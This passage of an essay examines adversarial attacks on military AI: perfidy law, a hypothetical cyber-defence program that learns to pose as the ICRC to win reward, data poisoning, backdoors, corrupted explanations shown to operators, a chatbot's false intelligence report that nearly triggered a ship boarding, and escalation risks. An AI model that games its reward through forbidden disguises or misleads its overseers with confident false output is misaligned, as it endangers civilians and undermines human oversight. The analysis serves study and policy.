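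Kwik and Velenczei, two of the convoy article's three authors, had earlier leaned towards Price's position. Kwik wrote in 2024 that he preferred to read "adversary" as a human, since machines merely execute their programming. Velenczei wrote in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) that it was very difficult, perhaps impossible, for an autonomous system to be the victim of perfidy under current law. The convoy article doesn't explain why they changed their minds, but it does address the gap in protection that their earlier reading would leave.

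Price's reading is closer to the rule's wording, but the functional reading serves its purpose better. A criminal court might have particular trouble convicting someone on the functional reading, because the definition it has to apply mentions persons. A government could still adopt the functional reading in its orders to its own forces.

The two readings give the same result if an officer sees the label "medical" and cancels a strike, because a human has trusted the signal. They differ when the software acts alone, and perhaps also in some systems with a human in charge. If a drone's software mistakes a vehicle for an ambulance and doesn't flag it, the operator may never see the vehicle or form any belief about it.

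The convoy would probably be unlawful even on Price's reading, because it misused recognised humanitarian codes. Price suggests extending the rule on protected emblems to images that only a machine would classify as a red cross. White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a harder case, in which a vehicle transmits apparently random noise that the enemy's software has learned to associate with medical convoys. Nobody would recognise the noise as a protected sign, so Article 37, read functionally, may be the only existing rule that covers it.

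Intent is also hard to establish when the deceiver can't see the software's output. A classifier with a fixed list of labels may label a striped truck "bus" or "ambulance" because it no longer matches "truck". The truck's crew only knows that the drone flew past. Kwik thinks intent to abuse the law would be easier to show if the deceiver had deliberately made the software assign a protected label. Under that approach, the Russian stripes are not perfidious even if they sometimes produce such a label by accident.

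Kwik is less sure about a pattern that makes software detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military base, so that it cancels a strike as disproportionate. Using real civilians in this way is human shielding, which is illegal. Kwik's first instinct is that using imaginary ones is not, because it puts nobody in danger. But after a few such tricks, the enemy may start to disregard reports of real civilians.

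No treaty specifically deals with these cases. The Lieber Institute is preparing a *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, and a workshop on the project included a panel on deception and harm, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026).

### Software that learns to pose as the Red Cross

The convoy's designers planned their deception. Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Kwik and the defence-technology executive Adriaan Wiese, considers software that might discover a similar trick without anyone intending it. Their example is a program that defends a military computer network and learns by trial and error. Its designers reward it for reducing successful attacks and let it set up decoy systems to confuse hackers. The program might learn from past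 data that hackers rarely attack the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and start making its network look like the ICRC's.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten attacks a day succeed against the undisguised network and four succeed when it imitates the ICRC. A program that is rewarded only for stopping attacks will choose the disguise. Its designers could add a penalty for misusing a protected sign, but a penalty smaller than the reward for stopping six attacks wouldn't change the choice. If hackers became more active, the same penalty might no longer be large enough. Since the law forbids the disguise however many attacks it would stop, the designers would do better to remove it from the program's options.

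Kwik and Wiese don't cite a program that has done this, so the danger is still hypothetical. It is plausible because trained programs often find loopholes their designers overlooked. For example, the first program trained against KataGo won by exploiting the rules for ending a game.

The law is stricter here than in the convoy case in one respect, because the ban on misusing protected signs is absolute. It applies whether or not the operators intended the misuse, and whether it fooled a person or a program. On a network, a copy of the ICRC's website with its emblem probably counts as a protected sign, but lawyers disagree about internet addresses and traffic data. Posing as an ordinary civilian network seems lawful if the program only defends itself, because no one is killed or injured.

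Kwik and Wiese recommend training these programs with explicit limits on which addresses and signs they may imitate. They also recommend wider use of secure digital emblems. The ICRC has developed one that uses cryptographic certificates, which a program would be very unlikely to forge, and has tested it at a NATO-linked exercise. The emblem would also have helped against the false convoy, because the surveillance system could have checked a certificate instead of trusting a code that anyone could copy.

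### Moving the risk onto civilians

A deception can be legal and still leave civilians worse off. Suppose a drone that attacks without an operator passes 50 soldiers and 1,000 civilians in a month. The figures in the table are invented.

| Condition of the drone | Soldiers attacked | Civilians attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 45 | 1 |
| Soldiers wear a pattern that hides them | 30 | 1 |
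| A trick makes the drone erratic | 30 | 10 |

Both tricks spare 15 soldiers, but the second leads to nine more civilian deaths. An army that can choose between them therefore has a strong moral reason to hide its soldiers instead of making the drone erratic, whatever its legal duties. Where armed systems operate near civilians, the same reason counts against using Boris Lopez's plan to flood enemy software with nonsense.

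Soldiers expect to face danger from the enemy, although conscripts didn't choose it. The nine civilians gain nothing from the trick and can't protect themselves from it. Kwik gives a precedent for shifting danger onto civilians. During the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake, presumably to draw the bombs away from their real targets. The British government was at least answerable to the people it put at risk, but the deceiver in the turtle story was not politically answerable to the townspeople, who lived under its enemy's occupation.

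A serious reply to this argument is that the owner may withdraw an unreliable weapon from the battlefield, and then it kills nobody. In the turtle story, the occupier withdraws every sentry gun. With the figures above, a normal drone would attack 24 civilians over two years, while an erratic one attacks ten a month. If its owner withdraws it after one month, the trick has spared 14 civilians. If the owner takes longer than about ten weeks, the drone will have attacked more civilians than it would have without the trick.

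Deceivers can't count on the enemy quickly withdrawing a damaged system, and Conti himself accepts that some adversaries might keep using one. The calculation also assumes that nothing replaces the drone. If its owner turns to unguided artillery instead, civilians may be worse off than before. The reply works best when the deceiver can disable a weapon completely, or has good reason to think that the enemy wants to avoid hitting civilians by mistake.

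The user of a brittle weapon has duties even before an adversary tries to fool the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) discusses the treaty rule that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, in peacetime as well as in war. A weapon that fires at random when it encounters a slightly altered object might fail such a review because it can't reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. But a review can miss a hidden backdoor.

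Kwik therefore holds users responsible only for tricks they could have foreseen and identified. This standard should become stricter over time. Researchers made the turtle in 2017, and anyone buying an automatic gun today should know that such patterns exist and test for them. A user who skips the tests can't excuse the deaths by pointing to the enemy's deception, because one side's violation doesn't cancel the other side's duties. The makers of the turtles would be guilty of attacking civilians, and an occupier that had ignored a known flaw could also be at fault for the same deaths, with neither side's blame reducing the other's.

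### What a human supervisor can catch

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) considers what adversarial inputs mean for "meaningful human control", the principle that people must have a real say over a weapon's use of force. The title refers to an experiment in which small changes to a picture of a school bus made software call it an ostrich. No human operator would have made that mistake, and Amoroso and colleagues argue that a person should therefore stay in the process as a "fail-safe".

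This is a good argument in the turtle case, because a guard who looked at the townspeople through the gun's camera would have seen toys. The argument is weaker when the person sees only the software's conclusion, or has only a few seconds to confirm it. The radiologists who followed false suggestions from a supposed AI made many more errors even though they had the mammograms in front of them.

Operators can ask the software to explain its conclusion, but an opponent may be able to corrupt the explanation too. Amoroso and colleagues describe a study in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck on a road. The software still recognised the truck correctly, but its explanation referred only to the cloudy sky behind it. An operator who saw that explanation might reject a correct result. This laboratory example doesn't show that anyone could do the same to a weapon in the field.

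These attacks also complicate the ICRC's 2021 call to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict or explain. Amoroso and colleagues point out that a weapon that was predictable in testing may become unpredictable once an enemy deceives it. They add that a ban on autonomous attacks against people would turn such weapons into decision-support systems, whose advice an enemy can still corrupt.

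Responsibility then extends to a third party, the operator. Articles of War considers whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the corrupted advice, and whether the deceiver could foresee that he would. An operator who accepts the label "rifle" when the object is obviously a toy turtle deserves blame. One who has only that label and four seconds to decide has little chance of preventing the deaths, and his presence mainly gives his superiors someone to blame.

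Better records of each attack would help to separate these cases. Amoroso and colleagues support a proposal by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, to make weapons automatically store evidence of the operator's part in each attack. An international body could ask for the records if it had grounds to suspect that a weapon had acted illegally on its own. The records would also provide some of the evidence needed for Kwik's test, but only if they included the original sensor images. If a log showed only the operator's approval, the turtle massacre would look like a properly supervised attack on armed men.

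## A Chinese ship nearly boarded, and the risk of escalation

In the spring of 2026, an AI chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to board the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Nobody has reported that China, Iran or anyone else deceived the chatbot. The mistake seems to have been an ordinary one, but it suggests what an opponent might achieve by causing one on purpose.

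### The near-boarding

An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined open-source information with signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and got the cargo wrong. The analyst also had AI write this up in the usual intelligence report format, and the report then circulated within the military.

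Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found the chatbot's error and stopped the operation before anyone boarded. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN relied on four unnamed people, only two of whom described the boarding party. The Pentagon and the command's Pacific branch, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says CNN also did not report where the ship was going. A later article, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the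 Target*, says the supposed components were going to Iran. That would fit the wartime setting, but it isn't part of CNN's account.

It isn't clear from the published accounts what prompted the closer look. A check that the rules required before any boarding would probably catch the next error, but one that happened only because an officer was suspicious might not be repeated.

### How the answer became an operation

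Mixing sources made the error harder to see. A chatbot typically writes its whole answer in the same confident style, whether a sentence comes from an intercepted message, a website or the model's own guess. A reader who knows that the answer draws on secret intercepts may trust all of it as much as the intercepts. Accounts differ on how the mixing happened. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied both kinds of material, while Schuler says the system combined them.

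Using AI a second time hid the problem further. Officers are used to reports in which an analyst has weighed the sources, and this one had the same format. If two other units repeat such a report in their own summaries, a commander may also believe that three sources agree when there is only one. CNN doesn't report that this happened.

The supposed cargo was also extremely rare, which should have made everyone more suspicious. Suppose analysts ask a chatbot about 20,000 ships, two of which carry nuclear components. The chatbot identifies both and is wrong about only one in 1,000 of the others. It then produces two correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are correct, even though 99.9% of its answers are. Such an alarm justifies checking the ship's manifest but is too unreliable to justify launching aircraft.

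The pressure to work quickly seems to have come more from the organisation than from the operation. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so the military probably had hours to check the report. But intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI pressures analysts to produce and share reports faster, according to The Indian Express. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to put leading AI models into the hands of three million military and civilian personnel. The agencies using these tools have no common standard for checking the tools' output.

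Automation bias probably contributed too. Several of CNN's sources said younger analysts in particular are used to AI tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, suggests that experience matters more than age. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the results may not apply to trained officers. Still, they suggest that a short introductory course could make automation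 bias worse. A force that gives chatbots to three million people will have many more users who know a little about AI than users who know a lot.

More recent research has studied chatbots directly. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, a habit the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's flattering manner gave users false confidence and reinforced what they already believed. In intelligence work, an analyst who asks whether a cargo might be nuclear components may be more likely to get a false "yes" than one who asks what the cargo is. Neither study tested intelligence analysts, and nobody has published the question the analyst asked about the ship.

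### What a deceiver could do

An opponent could try to cause such an error by falsifying the open-source half of the material. Merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and crews often fake these broadcasts. In 2023, tracking data showed more than 50 oil tankers sailing around Africa when they were actually entering Venezuelan waters, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative. The chatbot's mistake was about cargo, so a forged manifest or a false entry on a port's website would be closer to this case. An opponent could also transmit false messages, hoping American listeners would intercept them.

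The analyst might never see the forgery, only its effect on the answer. INSS (2026), an Israeli research institute, says data poisoning differs in this way from propaganda, which works only if people read it.

An opponent may also be able to test the deception in advance. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. If so, anyone can pay for a similar model, give it forged documents and see which ones mislead it. The opponent would still have to guess which ship the analyst would ask about and what the secret intercepts contained. Forging documents for many ships would improve the odds but also make discovery more likely.

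A third country that wanted the United States and China to clash could also plant the evidence. China would see the boarding as unprovoked, and the United States might suspect that China had planted the false cargo record to embarrass it.

### Would a boarding have led to war?

One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". This is one person's judgement, and a similar incident gives reason to doubt it. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. The American intelligence was wrong, though no chatbot was involved. China demanded an apology and didn't get one, but there was no fighting.

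According to The Week (2025), a US special operations team boarded a ship off Sri Lanka in November 2025 and confiscated Chinese-made components that were allegedly bound for Iran and could be used in guided missiles. The ship's nationality is unknown, but the seizure caused no clash with China. American forces then stopped merchant ships more often during the war with Iran. Fortune (2026) reported on 30 May that they had stopped six ships and redirected 116 since beginning a blockade on 17 April.

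A diplomatic crisis therefore seems much more likely than a war. But the Yinhe incident happened in peacetime, and the inspectors boarded in port with China's consent. An armed boarding at sea could have gone worse if the crew had resisted or if a Chinese warship had been close enough to intervene.

### Paths to escalation

The near-boarding was a false warning, in which software reports a threat that isn't there and a government acts on it. The danger depends on the planned response and how much time there is to check the warning. Unlike most missiles, a boarding party can turn back until the last minute. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that military AI can leave leaders less time to decide, even when it has no role in nuclear weapons, and that a decision-support system whose reasoning they can't follow may bias them towards acting.

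Escalation can also begin when a government doubts its own forces. It may know that an opponent can blind the software in its air defences, but not know whether the opponent has already done so. If it fears losing its missiles on the ground, it may fire first while they still work. One of the main aims of counter-AI is to make an enemy distrust its own systems, so success could lead the enemy to attack early as well as to decide more slowly.

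A government may also mistake a malfunction for an attack. Suppose a surveillance network fails, and nobody can tell from the failure itself what caused it. If a is how often attacks cause such a failure and f is how often ordinary faults do, the chance that this one was an attack is

a / (a + f)

Suppose ordinary faults cause ten such failures a year. In peacetime, officers might expect one attack in ten years, so the chance that a given failure came from an attack is 0.1 / 10.1, or about 1%. In a crisis, they might expect ten attacks a year, and the chance rises to 50%. The same failure therefore looks far more hostile in a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm. More use of AI could also raise f, the rate of ordinary faults, since complicated systems have more ways to fail.

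In the reverse case, engineers mistake an attack for a fault. They restart the system, which keeps things calm for a while but may encourage the attacker to go further. If they later realise that a dozen past faults were attacks, their government may respond to all of them at once.

A side that discovers a planted fault in its military AI during peacetime faces a different problem, because the fault's purpose is unclear. The opponent may have planted it as a precaution or to prepare for a war it has already decided on. The opponent may also be tempted to use the fault before engineers remove it from every system.

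The closest precedent is fairly reassuring. In February 2024, American agencies announced that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had broken into water, energy and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. The United States worked to remove the hackers but did not respond with force. A backdoor in the software that warns of missile attack might bring a harsher response, since the United States would have less time to find out what else was wrong.

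Corrupted data can also spread beyond the intended target. Homeland Security Newswire warns that a force trying only to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses, civilian deaths and escalation. Nuclear-related systems are a particular concern because some satellites and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack meant to confuse the enemy's conventional targeting could therefore look like an attempt to blind its nuclear warning system. SIPRI also warns about autonomous weapons that could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. These weapons would threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which might lead it to put its nuclear forces on higher alert.

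Automated systems may also react to each other faster than people can stop them. David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2020, compared this danger with "flash crashes", in which trading programs set each other off and prices collapse. Suppose two automated defences respond to each other, and each response is k times as strong as the one before. After n responses, the strength has changed by a factor of

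kⁿ

If k is 0.9, each response is weaker than the last and the exchange dies out. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth response is about 117 times as strong as the original action. Fifty responses take less than a minute at one per second. If officers took ten minutes over each, they would take more than eight hours, leaving time for someone to intervene by phone. Stock exchanges now have rules to limit the damage from such crashes, but no authority can suspend a battle between two armies.

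### How much AI adds to the danger

Three policy studies have examined these risks and differ in how much they attribute to AI itself. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, produced *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* in 2026 with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. The study concludes that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. However, the consequences can be worse once a force depends on AI to see and decide. The study also concludes that effects on the ground drive escalation, whether or not a weapon uses AI.

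The researchers interviewed experts, modelled scenarios and held an off-the-record workshop in Washington. They asked the participants to rank possible responses to an imaginary attack in the Baltic region, in which large numbers of AI-enabled drones overwhelm the defences.

| Response | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic action and electronic warfare | Most preferred |
| Kinetic strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons | Next |
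| Nuclear explosion for its electromagnetic pulse | Highly escalatory and politically unacceptable |

The last option was on the list because an electromagnetic pulse can burn out the electronics that AI runs on. The participants rejected it even when presented as a tool of "information warfare". This is modest evidence that an attacker's use of AI would not by itself make NATO countries consider nuclear weapons. But an invited group in Washington may judge differently from a government under attack, and a Russian group might have ranked the options differently. The imaginary attack also used AI as a weapon, so the ranking is weak evidence of how a government would respond if somebody corrupted its own AI.

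The near-boarding partly supports the Atlantic Council's conclusion. The chatbot's answer was harmless until people prepared to act on it, and sending armed sailors or marines aboard the Chinese ship would have been just as provocative if a human analyst had made the mistake. But leaders respond to what they believe has happened, so a false report that an enemy has sunk a ship can, if they believe it, influence them much as a real sinking would, at least until somebody contacts the ship.

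According to the study, people are also more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, because they can be manipulated or biased and may lose skills as they delegate more to machines. The study also warns that complicated AI systems can fail in ways that are hard to tell apart from foreign interference, which is the attribution problem described by the formula above.

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023), by Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim of Georgetown University's CSET, puts more weight on the technology. Hoffman and Kim argue that AI brings a new source of uncertainty because its users can't be sure when it will fail, and that failures can combine with human and strategic pressures to cause miscalculation. They recommend making failures less likely and limiting the consequences of those that still happen. This doesn't really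 contradict the Atlantic Council, since a familiar kind of vulnerability can still be harder to predict in a new system.

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which RAND Europe published on 29 September for the British Foreign Office, examines how deliberate attacks on AI in military or infrastructure systems could affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. Credibility matters because a threat deters an enemy only if the enemy thinks the forces behind it will work. RAND Europe concludes that such attacks could undermine strategic stability, and that earlier research and proposals for regulation have paid them little attention because that work is mostly based on the assumption that the AI works. That criticism seems right, but we still have hardly any evidence from real attacks on military AI, so all three studies depend largely on reasoning and expert opinion.

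### Doubt as a reason for caution

Doubt about AI may also prevent escalation. A leader who isn't sure whether a warning is real, or whether a weapon will work, has a reason to wait. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles and he distrusted the new system. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the warning.

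*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a wargame study on a related subject by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, gives this argument some support. It put 580 players in a crisis where one or both sides might be able to hack the other's nuclear command system. Players who feared that their own system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Players who were confident they could hack the enemy posed the greater danger, because that confidence encouraged aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable players were also more inclined to automate their response or to give subordinates advance authority to decide on it.

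The game was about hacking in general, and its players knew that no real missiles would be fired. Still, it suggests that an army that believes it can reliably disable an enemy's AI may be more dangerous than an enemy that doubts its own AI. Counter-AI methods are particularly likely to create false confidence because a force often can't test them against the real system before using them.

The effect of doubt depends on what the leader doubts. Petrov doubted a warning, so he waited. A commander who doubts that the missiles will still work tomorrow may want to fire them today. Constant doubt is also dangerous, because an officer who has dismissed 20 false alarms may dismiss the real one. A deceiver could exploit this by causing false alarms before a real attack.

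### Restraints between states

The most widely supported restraint is to keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Both governments give up little by agreeing, because neither wants software to start a nuclear war. But the agreement covers only the decision itself, so AI could still sort the satellite images and write the intelligence summaries that a president reads beforehand. People also made the decision to prepare to board the Chinese ship, and they based it on false information.

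States could go further and promise not to tamper with each other's nuclear warning and command systems. Such a promise would also protect the side that makes it, since an enemy whose systems work properly is less likely to fire by mistake. As a precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The difficulty today is that systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces are also attractive targets in a conventional war.

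Governments can also require people to check what AI produces. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that one of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. In the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot battery's system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot the jet down, killing both crew members. The Patriot used hand-written rules, not machine learning, but a supervisor with a wrong label and one minute to decide would have the same problem with either.

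There was much more time to check the report on the ship. A useful rule would forbid using force on the basis of an AI-assisted report until a second analyst, who hasn't seen the AI's conclusion, has read the original sources. Reports would also need to show which statements came from a model. The second reading might take a few hours in a case like the near-boarding, but it would be impossible during a missile attack. Governments can adopt such a rule without negotiating with anyone. The Atlantic Council also recommends teaching commanders more about AI, which it calls "an instrument of restraint", and rehearsing with backup communications. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that the teaching would have to be thorough.

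Incident channels are meant to handle errors that get past these checks. On 25 September 2026, a week after CNN's story, the United States announced an AI incident channel and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Chinese analysts had called for something similar a few days before. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports their view that the two countries could set up crisis mechanisms without sharing their algorithms.

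The channel would be most useful when both sides want to avoid a fight. After a mistaken boarding, Washington could explain the error before Beijing decided how to respond. If a third country had planted the evidence, the two governments could compare what they knew. But one side may refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Each side may also suspect the other of passing off a deliberate attack as a software error.

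A general promise not to tamper with military AI would be much harder to enforce. Inspectors can't count backdoors the way they can count missile silos from satellites. To prove that China had corrupted an American model, for example, the United States might have to show China or a neutral inspector the model and its training data, which it has good reason to keep secret. China could reply that the evidence was forged, or that somebody else was responsible. There would often be several plausible suspects, because attacking an AI system can take less expertise and money than building one, according to the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. Sabotage also requires much the same access as spying, which no major power is likely to give up.

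A narrower promise would have a better chance. States could agree not to tamper with nuclear warning systems or hospitals, and to tell each other when they find signs of tampering there. Neither side could verify the other's compliance, so each would still have to protect its own systems. But a state that tampered with warning systems would risk provoking a nuclear war by mistake, which gives it a reason to comply even without verification.
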